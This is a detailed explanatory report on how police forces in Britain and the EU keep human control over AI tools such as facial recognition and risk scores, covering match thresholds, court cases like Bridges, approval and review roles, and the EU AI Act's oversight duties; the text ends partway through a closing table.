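# Human control and monitoring of AI tools used by police: when to add the controls and who must approve them

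## What police AI tools do and what human control of them means

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, read number plates, estimate who may offend again, sort through video and draft documents. Human control of these tools means the rules, job roles and software functions that let people decide whether a force has a tool, when officers may use it, whether to believe what it produces and when to switch it off. The operator, meaning the officer or staff member who runs a tool or acts on its output, shares this control with senior officers and outside regulators, who may never see the tool in use.

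No complete list of these tools exists. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) identifies 58 across policing, the courts, prisons and probation, based on public sources and 16 interviews, and warns that there may be many more. Most serve the early stages of a case, as 43 of the 58 have a use in investigation and only two in charging decisions. Commercial suppliers built 57 per cent of them, so a force must often control software it did not write.

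The main international guidance is the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, by the police organisation INTERPOL and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The idea came from a July 2018 meeting where police representatives raised the difficulty of using AI responsibly (INTERPOL and UNICRI, *README File*, 2024). The European Union helped fund the toolkit, 56 outside experts advised on it, and agencies in 15 countries tested it. The toolkit, which is voluntary, first appeared in June 2023, and the current text dates from February 2024.

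### The main kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What an officer may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Video of people passing a camera, and a watchlist | An alert pairing a passer-by's face with a similar watchlist image | Compare the two faces and approach the person |
| Retrospective facial recognition | A stored image of an unknown person, and a database of known faces | A ranked list of similar faces | Pick out a likely match and pass it on as a lead |
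| Number plate reader | Camera images of vehicles, and a list of vehicles of interest | The plate as text, with time and place, and an alert if the list contains it | Check the entry and stop the vehicle |
| Risk score | Records about people or places, such as past offences | A number, a category or a map of likely trouble | Decide whom to visit or where to patrol |
| Footage analysis | CCTV, phone or body-worn video | Moments at which the software detects a face, weapon or vehicle | Watch those moments and follow them up |
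| Text tools | Recordings, statements or messages, often with an instruction | A transcript, translation, summary or draft | Correct the text and use it, or choose what to read in full |

Live facial recognition compares passing faces with a watchlist, a set of images of wanted or missing people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. Every force uses retrospective facial recognition. South Wales and Gwent officers also have a phone app that searches for the face of someone who cannot or will not give a name. *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's professional guidance for British officers, treats such app searches as fundamentally different from live use because a person chooses the image to submit, while a live camera captures every passing face.

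Plate readers have a simpler job, but they can misread a character or check a correctly read plate against an out-of-date list. Risk scores depend far more on past data. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) describes their predictions as extrapolations from existing data, so a gap or bias in old police records can carry over into the score.

Forces can also chain tools. Taka and colleagues give the example of software that transcribes a recording and passes the text to a second program, which summarises it. An officer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the first program transcribed a word wrongly.

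### Similarity scores and match thresholds

Facial recognition software compares the features of the faces in two photographs and produces a similarity score, a number for how alike they are. The score does not establish that the photographs show the same person. The system reports a possible match when the score is above a set level, called the match threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of wrong people the system reports, but also makes it miss more of the right ones.

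Lowering the threshold for a match helps a facial recognition search find the right person, but it can also return many more strangers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database, their shared store of custody photographs. The test compared images of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm found the right person in 91.9 per cent of searches where that person was in the database, and it returned nobody when the person was absent. At 0.8 it found 99.0 per cent, but 2.7 per cent of searches for absent people produced a stranger. At 0.7 it found 99.8 per cent, but 32.6 per cent of searches for absent people produced strangers. With no threshold, every search returns candidates, all of them wrong if the person is not in the database.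 Most of the test photographs were clear and well posed, unlike many stills from shop cameras.

A match score measures likeness, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a correct match. INTERPOL's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation*, part of the toolkit, can give that impression because it describes a system set at 99 per cent as 99 per cent confident. Each algorithm also has its own scale, so thresholds cannot be compared between algorithms. According to Computer Weekly, an earlier laboratory test found that the live system used in London and South Wales could treat demographic groups equitably at a threshold of 0.6. The difference in scales means that this threshold cannot be called laxer or stricter than 0.9 on the database algorithm.

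The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database, which the software cannot measure. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 searches at the 0.8 threshold, with the laboratory's error rates. If 500 of the unknown people are in the database, about 495 searches return the right person and about 14 return only strangers. If only 100 are in it, 99 searches return the right person and about 24 return only strangers, or roughly one in five of the searches that produce a candidate. A match is therefore a lead that may be wrong. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings says that police treat search results as intelligence and not as evidence, and must look for other support before acting on them.

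INTERPOL's text leaves the choice of threshold to developers, while the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves it to the police. A dispute over the database search suggests that the British guide is closer to practice. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that yielded a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. The drop in matches is weak evidence that the lower threshold was better, because we don't know how many of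 the lost leads pointed to the right person. But the dispute does show that one decision made far from any operator can determine whose faces the operator sees. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises forces a replacement algorithm from 2027.

### What INTERPOL and UNICRI mean by human control

The toolkit defines human control and oversight as people's ability and opportunity to supervise an AI system properly, engage with it and step in, both while developers build it and while police use it. Ability and opportunity are separate requirements. A well-trained officer with only four seconds to judge an alert has the ability but not the opportunity, and extra time does not make up for a lack of training.

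INTERPOL's toolkit divides the means of securing this control into two kinds. The first is functions built into the system that keep humans in charge while it runs, such as a screen that shows both faces side by side or a command that halts the search. The second is organisational structures that give humans "the last word regarding certain decisions", such as a rule that only an officer of a certain rank may approve a deployment. Neither is much use alone, since a stop command achieves little if nobody on duty has the authority to use it, and rules about who decides don't help much if the software acts before that person sees anything. The toolkit adds that the humans concerned must properly understand the system, and that they and the structures around them must be independent.

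The phrase "certain decisions" doesn't specify which decisions. The 2023 edition of INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* was firmer, and its passage on human autonomy required humans to have the final say in any decision that affects humans, especially in a field with stakes as high as policing. The 2024 revision dropped that sentence from the passage.

Both editions describe highly autonomous systems as "generally not recommended" in law enforcement, because their decisions can directly affect people's lives. These are systems that can make decisions about the real world and act on them without human supervision or intervention. The advice would apply to a camera that locked a station gate after a possible match with nobody watching, but not to one that only alerted an officer to the match. The toolkit also holds police staff ultimately responsible for any decision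 they make with the help of AI, which is hard to defend if the system gave them no chance to intervene.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Three terms describe the human's role in using these tools. "Human in the loop" means that a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. Live facial recognition works this way when it produces an alert, because an officer compares the face on camera with the watchlist image and decides whether to approach the person.

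A human on the loop watches the system work and can step in, but does not approve each result. For example, INTERPOL and UNICRI describe software that sorts thousands of messages from a suspect's phone and flags the suspicious ones. An investigator is on the loop if she samples the software's sorting as it runs and can halt it when it starts to miss threats. Their toolkit presents this arrangement as an option when approving every output would be too burdensome.

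A human in command decides whether and how the force uses the system, taking into account its wider effects on groups of people and on legal duties. For example, a chief constable is in command when they refuse to put live cameras outside places of worship or withdraw the cameras from the whole force.

A single tool often needs people in all three positions, because the person in the loop sees only what the software flags. When a live system fails to recognise a wanted man, it raises no alert, and the officer beside the camera has nothing to approve or reject. Only someone who reviews the system's overall performance can discover such misses.

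### Approval, authorisation, checking and review

Adoption approval is the decision that a force may buy, build or start using a tool. Use authorisation is the decision that officers may use an adopted tool for one operation, search or case. The authorising officer, a senior officer outside the team running the tool, makes this second decision and is accountable for it. For example, a force might approve live facial recognition once, then need a new authorisation each time it uses a camera van in a high street.

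An operator checking an output looks at only one alert, candidate or draft and asks whether it is right. Review takes place after use, when a supervisor, auditor or regulator examines what officers did with the tool. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the UK's data protection regulator reviewed five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107 recommendations. The forces accepted all of them at least in part.

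The people who make these decisions know different things, although the decisions are easy to confuse because each amounts to a person saying yes or no. Whoever approves adoption can study test results and the law but cannot foresee the details of each later operation. The authorising officer knows the place, the date and the watchlist but cannot retest the algorithm. The operator has two pictures to compare. A reviewer arrives too late to prevent a mistake but can spot patterns that no single case reveals, such as most of the false alerts falling on one group. One decision can also be wrong when another is right, as when an operator correctly rejects every false match during a deployment that nobody should have authorised.

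### One search, from image to arrest

Suppose a man robs a shop in England and a camera records his face. A retrospective search would then run roughly as follows, and a person could stop it at several points.

1. The investigator takes a still from the footage and asks for a search. She can stop here if a witness or a bank card has already identified the man.
2. A trained operator receives the image, and can turn it down if it is too blurred or if the request gives no proper reason. Where the force requires a use authorisation for the search, the authorising officer can refuse it.
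3. The software compares the face with about 19 million custody images and lists the most similar. Nobody intervenes in the comparison itself. The people who set the threshold and the length of the list have already had their say.
4. The operator compares the candidates with the still by eye. If none convinces, the search ends without a lead.
5. If the operator confirms a match, the investigator examines it again and looks for other evidence, such as phone records or clothing. She can drop the lead if nothing supports it.
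6. An officer decides whether to arrest, on all the evidence, and can hold back if the face is all there is.

In steps 4 and 5, two people compare the same pair of pictures. Their judgments are not fully independent, because the investigator knows that a colleague has already said yes, and both people are open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

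In a live facial recognition deployment, most of the deliberation happens before the camera is turned on. Officers must justify the operation, set the place and time, and draw up the watchlist, and a refusal at that stage stops the deployment. Once the camera is running, the officers who receive an alert compare the faces and decide on the street whether to approach. If they do, the conversation that follows is the last chance to catch a mistake before an arrest, but by then they have already stopped the wrong person. Wilding and Boffey describe the case of Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly identified. Officers did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

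## The legal and ethical limits that the controls enforce

Human rights, data protection and equality law limit what police may do with AI tools, and fair trial rules limit how prosecutors may rely on the results. A force can break these laws without anyone intending to, for example when an officer adds a name to a watchlist because no rule forbids it. Controls such as a required signature or a test report make a particular person consider each limit while there is still time to comply.

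### Legal basis, necessity and proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. Police may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and only when necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. A general power to fight crime does not meet the first condition for a tool as intrusive as live facial recognition. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explained that, to meet it, the force must publish its rules, people must be able to foresee how the rules will affect them, and the rules must not give officers so much discretion that everything depends on their will. A published policy enforces this limit by setting criteria that the authorising officer must apply to each operation.

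Police need a legal basis for keeping the photographs used in facial recognition, as well as for using the cameras. Computer Weekly's *UK police facial recognition* reports that the High Court ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people on the same terms as those of convicted people. Ten years later, the police chiefs' lead on records warned colleagues that forces might be keeping an estimated 19 million images unlawfully. The Metropolitan Police allows only lawfully held images on its watchlists, so whoever approves a watchlist needs a way to check that the force can still lawfully keep each photograph.

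British courts apply a four-part test, which appears in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The measure must have an aim important enough to justify limiting a right, be rationally connected to that aim, be no more intrusive than the aim requires, and strike a fair balance between the individual and the community.

Suppose a police force wants to use software that scans a suspect's phone for images of child sexual abuse. The assessment has five steps, starting with the legal basis.

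1. The officer identifies the warrant or statutory power that allows a search of the phone's contents, since a power to seize a phone may not cover reading it.
2. She states the aim. Protecting children from abuse is important enough to justify a very intrusive search, but proving a minor theft might not be.
3. She checks that the software can achieve the aim, using test results that show how many abuse images it finds and how many innocent ones it flags.
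4. She looks for a less intrusive way to get the same result. Comparing the phone's pictures with known abuse images might be enough, without any scan of the messages.
5. She weighs the remaining intrusion against the strength of the suspicion. The phone also holds pictures and messages from friends and relatives whom nobody suspects, so she may narrow the dates the software covers or the number of people who see the results.

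To enforce necessity and proportionality, a force can require officers to write down these answers before the scan. An officer who writes the reasons afterwards already knows what was on the phone, and finding abuse images makes almost any search look justified.

The record also has to be specific, because wording that fits every deployment cannot help a reviewer tell a justified one from an unjustified one. The Metropolitan Police requires its authorising officers to decide that live facial recognition is "necessary and not just desirable". Computer Weekly asked the force several times how particular deployments met the legal test, and got the same answer each time. The force gave that answer to a journalist, so it does not prove that the officers' own records were identical.

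### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, brought the first major British case on police facial recognition. South Wales Police had used live cameras on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Bridges said the cameras had captured his face on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. A lower court dismissed his claim, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of five grounds.

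The judges' main objection was that the force's rules left too much to individual officers, starting with the choice of whom to put on a watchlist. The watchlists used on the shopping street included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect every suspect in the force's area. Watchlists could also include people of possible interest for intelligence. In its documents, the force told officers to consider the size of the list, the quality of the images and the reasons for including someone, but it set no limit on the kinds of people they could add. Written categories of who can be listed fix this problem if the authorising officer checks the actual list against them.

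The documents did not set a rule for where the cameras could go either. They only described past deployments, from music and sporting events to indoor arenas. A senior commander normally made the decision, but the judges held that the commander's rank did not make up for the missing rule. Senior approval is therefore a weak control when the person giving it has no criteria to apply. The judges' one example of a criterion was reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location. Forces later wrote authorisation rules covering both questions.

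Bridges lost on proportionality. The system deleted unmatched faces almost instantly, so the judges considered its effect on him negligible, and they refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people who walked past. This gives only limited support to mass scanning, because the judges had already found the deployments unlawful and did not need to decide the point. They also accepted that a court might have to weigh the effect on everyone if someone challenged a general policy rather than two particular deployments. They called the automatic deletion crucial, so a force should require it from its supplier and test that it works.

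The force had also prepared a data protection impact assessment. The law requires this document before risky processing of personal data, and it must set out the risks to people and the measures against them. The judges rejected several criticisms of the assessment because it discussed privacy and recognised that the cameras would capture large numbers of people. However, the force wrongly assumed that the deployments complied with Article 8, so the assessment did not address the risks of letting officers choose the people and places so freely. An independent reviewer who can send the assessment back before the force approves adoption is the best safeguard against a mistake like this, because the project team is likely to share the assumption.

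### Equal treatment

Bridges also won on a final ground, the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. South Wales Police broke the duty because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. Bridges did not have to show that it was, and no evidence before the court showed that it was.

The force relied on figures from one of its officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts and found that 208 were false. About 98 per cent of both the true and the false alerts concerned white people, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. But he did not know the ethnicity of everyone who had passed the cameras, because the system had deleted their data. About three of the false alerts concerned people who were not white, and nobody could tell whether that was disproportionate without knowing how many such people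 had walked past. In his figures, 82 per cent of alerts for women were also false, compared with 66 per cent for men, although many of the women's false alerts involved two watchlist faces with unusually generic features.

The manufacturer's witness said the software's training data included a wide mix of ethnic groups and roughly equal numbers of men and women, but the company would not release the details. The Court of Appeal found this commercial secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police force from a duty it could not delegate.

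Two people, including at least one police officer, had to accept a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The lower court had called this human check an important failsafe, but it did not help the force on appeal. The appeal judges said that people also misidentify faces, and that the duty concerns what a force finds out about its software before using it.

Testing across demographic groups before adoption enforces this limit. The duty also applies during trials and afterwards, so one test at the start is not enough. Live systems delete the faces they do not match, so a force cannot calculate error rates for each group from ordinary deployments. It needs a controlled test with volunteers, where the testers know who walked past the camera.

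### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

Shaun Thompson, whom London's cameras wrongly matched in February 2024, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a second major case. The Metropolitan Police asked for a pause to review its policy and published a new one that September. Panopticon's *AI and Policing* points out that the force had an advantage over South Wales Police because it knew exactly what had troubled the judges in Bridges. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories that had covered victims, people at risk of harm and associates of others on the list.

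The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists three situations in which the policy allows live facial recognition. Officers may use it at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective security operations such as those for major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person is likely to be. The claimants accepted that police could lawfully use the technology, but argued that the hotspot category was so loose that officers could pick almost any busy part of London.

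In April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It found that the policy set clear criteria for the purpose, the people and the place, and required senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment that covers the risk of deterring lawful protest. The claimants had objected that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges read the phrase as the force's collective, evidence-based experience, used alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. They also refused to consider expert evidence about how much of London the policy covered, because a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary. A policy can therefore pass this test and still permit cameras across much of a city.

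The judges also rejected the argument that the technology had become more intrusive since Bridges. According to Big Brother Watch, police scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025, many times the South Wales total. Those numbers might have mattered more if the claimants had challenged the policy's proportionality, but they had not.

The claimants also did not bring a claim under the equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges' remark that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". That remark reflects the case they heard and is not a finding that the software treats everyone equally. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* notes that the ruling covers only the Metropolitan Police's general policy. Another force with vaguer rules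 could therefore still lose. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it.

### Decisions by software alone

Article 11 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, the 2016 law on how police handle personal data, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Police may not make such a decision if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them, unless a law permits it and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as ethnicity or biometrics, and they completely prohibit profiling that uses such data and results in discrimination.

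The ban covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so most police tools avoid it because an officer makes the final decision. But an officer who accepts every risk score without reading the file isn't exercising any judgment. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a police risk score that officers almost always follow. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly treats a decision as solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it.

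A person must be free to depart from the software's output to enforce this limit, and Thompson's experience shows that a person without that freedom provides little protection. The software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted he was the wanted man but still threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch, they did so even though he had shown them several identity documents. A ban on purely automated decisions would not have helped him, since officers made every decision, but a rule that officers must let a person go once the documents rule out the match might have.

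### Disclosure to the defence

A defendant has a right to test the case against them, including the software that led police to them. *State v Arteaga*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in June 2023, arose from an armed robbery. A state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent footage to the New York police, whose search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses later picked him out of sets of photographs.

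Arteaga's lawyers asked for information about the software and its error rates, the analyst's qualifications, any changes the analyst had made to the image, and the other candidates. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed that decision because the defence needed the material to challenge the reliability of the search and the quality of the investigation. For example, the other candidates might include somebody who looked more like the robber.

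The ruling binds only trial courts in New Jersey, but it shows what a force anywhere should record. An operator needs to save the original image, the edited version, the settings, the full list of candidates and the reasons for choosing one of them. If nobody saves the list when the system shows it, a later search may not reproduce it because the database has changed. The supplier's contract also matters because a force cannot disclose error rates that the supplier refuses to share.

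### Whom to hold responsible

Many police forces and guidance bodies want a named person to answer for each use of an AI tool. The ethical case is that anyone harmed deserves an explanation from a person who could have acted differently. Naming someone also discourages people from assuming that somebody else has checked. If nobody is named, the operator can blame the software, the supplier can blame the settings and the chief can blame the operator.

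But the named person may be blamed for a system they could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly an aircraft with unreliable speed readings. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the automation had given them little practice for that situation.

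A police operator who approves a false match can be in a similar position, since other people chose the software and the threshold. An inquiry may find that she didn't follow her training, without changing anything else.

To be responsible for her decisions about alerts, an operator must be able to reject an alert without having to justify herself to an impatient colleague, have long enough to compare the faces, and know how often the system makes mistakes. Even then, she is not responsible for the choice of software or the threshold, so a named person must be responsible for each of those decisions. The equality ruling in Bridges supports this, because the judges placed the duty to investigate bias on the force as a whole and did not let it rely on the officers checking alerts.

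### What follows a breach

Bridges won only a declaration, a formal statement by the court that the force had acted unlawfully, and both sides agreed that he needed nothing more. Holgate and Farbey record that Thompson and Carlo withdrew their original claims, including the one over Thompson's stop, under a December 2024 agreement, and that Thompson was to receive a settlement sum. No court therefore ruled on whether the officers had treated him lawfully. A settlement can also require new rules, as one did in Detroit after a wrongful arrest.

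Unlawful use of a tool does not automatically keep its results out of a criminal trial. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge in England and Wales may exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. American courts usually exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search, but a facial recognition search does not necessarily count as one. Excluding evidence also does not help people like Thompson, whom police stop and then release without charge.

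An officer who breaks the force's rules, including its rules on chatbots, may face misconduct proceedings. These proceedings work best against deliberate misuse, such as using facial recognition to search for a former partner. They are a poor response to an honest mistake that bad software or a rushed procedure made likely.

Regulators can act even when nobody sues, but their powers vary. When the Court of Appeal decided Bridges, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner could encourage police to follow the government's code on cameras but could not enforce it. The Information Commissioner had enforcement powers under data protection law. In November 2026 the Home Office announced new laws on facial recognition and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use this and future technologies.

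## When controls have to be planned and built

Courts and regulators usually examine a police tool after officers have used it, when it is too late to add some controls. For example, South Wales Police never carried out a bias test, which it needed to plan before deploying its cameras.

INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024) divides the life of a police AI system into stages. A force plans the system, designs or buys it, and then uses and monitors it. If monitoring reveals a serious fault, the force returns to planning to improve the system or takes it out of use. The workbook consists mostly of forms that the project team fills in at each stage. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems*, a guide for project leads in British forces, covers similar steps. Neither document creates legal duties, so both depend on someone in the force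 insisting on proper answers.

### Planning

At the planning stage, INTERPOL and UNICRI ask whether the system will make decisions on its own, whether its outputs could affect people's lives, and whether humans are guaranteed a chance to intercept or evaluate those outputs. A person can only intercept an output they receive before anyone acts on it, so the force needs to decide early where each result will go. If a number plate reader sends its alerts straight to patrol cars, nobody in the control room can stop a bad one. Adding a human check later would mean changing the software, the staffing and the response times.

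The team also lists any gaps in the planned oversight and states how accurate the system must be for the force to accept it. The team should set that figure before it sees any results, because people who have spent a year on a project will be tempted to lower the figure if the product disappoints. INTERPOL and UNICRI say that a force should end a project that does not work, whatever it has already spent.

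British guidance puts more emphasis on the cost of human control. The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) tells forces to budget for the human in the loop as well as the software, and to ask whether they can act on the extra information the tool produces. Suppose a new search tool raises a force's face searches to 300 a week. If an operator needs 15 minutes to compare the candidates properly, the comparisons take 75 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. If 100 of the searches produce a lead and an investigator needs three hours to look for other evidence on each lead, the force needs another eight people. A force that has paid only for the software will probably end up with hurried comparisons, a queue of unchecked leads, or both.

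The College also advises forces to consult their lawyers, data protection staff, security team and analysts at the start, because problems found late can delay or derail a project. The 2025 text told forces to make sure that prosecutors, who have to rely on the results in court, were content to receive AI-assisted documents. The College of Policing's updated *Scoping, risk and commissioning* requires forces whose tools may affect evidence to work closely with the Crown Prosecution Service and follow the procedure that the Service has agreed with the police chiefs.

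Deciding against AI altogether is also cheapest at the planning stage. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) says that a force considering a tool to predict which young people might become involved in knife crime, for example, should compare it with the analysis the force can already do. It also suggests that forces with little experience start with uses further from the front line, such as removing personal details from documents.

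### Design or procurement

Once a police force starts to build a system, INTERPOL and UNICRI ask it what level of human control is appropriate, what will make that control meaningful and informed, and whether an operator can stop the system safely and in time. A force that buys a system answers the same questions and must also ask whether the vendor can demonstrate the control measures.

The stop command appears in the design and procurement forms but not in the later form on use, which makes sense because a force usually cannot add one to finished software on its own. The word "safely" matters because cutting off a shared system mid-operation might lose alerts that officers are waiting for, although stopping a single face search does no harm. In a useful demonstration, the force's own staff would reject a match, halt a batch of searches, and check that the log recorded both actions.

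The College warns that the more ready-made a tool is, the less a force can adapt it or modify it to reduce bias. Developing a tool jointly with a supplier makes later changes easier, but may take more time and money. For a tool from a commercial supplier, the contract is often the force's last good chance to secure controls.

In their procurement checklist, INTERPOL and UNICRI ask whether intellectual property or confidentiality terms could stop the force from auditing the algorithm, test data or code on demand. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, quotes a legal association's evidence that public buyers should use their purchasing power to demand access, so they can test suppliers' claims about accuracy and bias. That power is greatest before the force signs the contract, because once officers rely on the tool, the supplier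 knows the force would find it hard to give up.

The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) adds several points to settle with a supplier:

- how the supplier will manage changes and new versions of the software
- every purpose for which the supplier will use police data
- which risks the force will own and which the supplier will own
- when the supplier's involvement will end, and what knowledge it must pass on before then

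It also suggests rolling short-term contracts, which preserve some of the force's bargaining power, though a supplier may be less willing to build special features for a customer who could soon leave. Another term would require suppliers to declare whether a product contains AI, since a force cannot plan controls for AI it does not know it has.

Some of these terms can conflict. INTERPOL and UNICRI want contracts to include regular software upgrades, but each upgrade may replace the version that the force tested. A force therefore needs advance notice of changes and the right to delay them until it has decided whether to reapprove the tool.

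### Use, monitoring and decommissioning

For a system already in use, INTERPOL and UNICRI ask how and when users can intervene in its processes, who is responsible for overseeing it, and how often the force checks that the oversight works. They also ask whether independent people assess the system's harmful effects and how the force measures staff reliance on it. A force can answer these questions properly only if it made the right choices earlier. For example, it needs software that records rejections to find out how often operators reject a match.

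The planning form includes a question about which team would be responsible for decommissioning, which has no separate form. At every later stage, the team must set out a plan for decommissioning in case it becomes necessary. For a face search tool, the plan would need to cover the images the supplier holds, the method investigators will use instead, and the search records. The force has to keep those records after it stops using the software because a convicted person may appeal years later.

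### The signed management decision

After the questions on principles at each stage, someone has to judge whether the project sufficiently fulfils five of them: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend that staff who did not answer the earlier questions do this. A manager then chooses to proceed, not to proceed, or to first improve how the project meets particular principles, and signs and dates the form. Keeping a tool in use requires the same decision again.

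The form does not define "sufficiently", and a poor answer on one principle does not automatically stop the project. A manager can therefore approve a tool over the team's objections. The signature at least identifies who did so, and the written justifications show what that person knew. The protection this gives depends on who signs and how independent they are.

Refusing a project costs more at each later stage. A manager who stops it during planning loses some staff time, but after procurement may have to pay for a contract that delivers nothing. There is therefore good reason to put the hardest questions in the first form, although the stop command doesn't appear in the workbook until the design or procurement stage.

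### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and police forces

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires some of this planning. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A police force that buys a tool is usually the deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for searching a database of faces.

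The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

Oversight measures can take two forms, and a system may need both. The provider builds some measures into the product where this is technically feasible, for example a screen that shows two faces side by side. It leaves others to the deployer, for example giving operators enough time for each comparison. The provider has to identify all of these measures before it sells the system or puts it into service. A police force should therefore ask for the full list before buying, and check whether it has the resources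 for its own share.

The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
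- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

These abilities depend on the police force as well as the product, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also has a rule on verification by two people, with an exception that can apply to police.

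The European Commission's *Article 27*, in the version adopted in 2024, also requires public bodies, including police forces, to assess how their use of most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before they deploy them. The assessment describes how, when and how often the force will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also sets out how the force will carry out human oversight, what it will do if the harm occurs, and how people can complain. The force must normally send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products.

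The force must complete this assessment before it first uses the tool. It may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but has to update it if the facts change. Legally, a force could sign a contract and install the software before starting the assessment. If it then found that the tool lacked an essential control, it would have to pay for a change or abandon the purchase. The force would do better to draft the assessment during planning, alongside the data protection assessment it is meant to complement, and finish it once the supplier has provided the details.

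### The Act's postponed timetable

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as face search tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisors were not in place on time. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

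Older systems have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully put a system on the EU market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers the type and model, so it includes copies sold later. If a supplier sells a search tool to a force in Lyon in November 2027, a force in Turin could buy the same unchanged tool in 2029, and both would have until August 2030 to comply. The grace period does not apply to the Act's outright prohibitions.

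Because of the delay, nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works in practice. The delay also gives forces a reason to make the abilities listed in Article 14 a condition of purchase now, rather than wait for the law. British forces, which are outside the Act, can do the same, and suppliers that sell in both Britain and the EU may already be preparing the necessary functions.

### A face search tool, control by control

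For a hypothetical force that wants to buy a retrospective face search tool, the table below shows the latest stage at which the force can add each control cheaply and what it loses by waiting.

| Control | Latest cheap stage | What the force loses if it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits on the offences that justify a search and the databases officers may use | Planning | The contract, tests and training may all suit a wider use than the law allows |
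| A record of how often investigators identify suspects without the tool, and how long it takes | Planning | Once everybody uses the tool, the force has no fair comparison |
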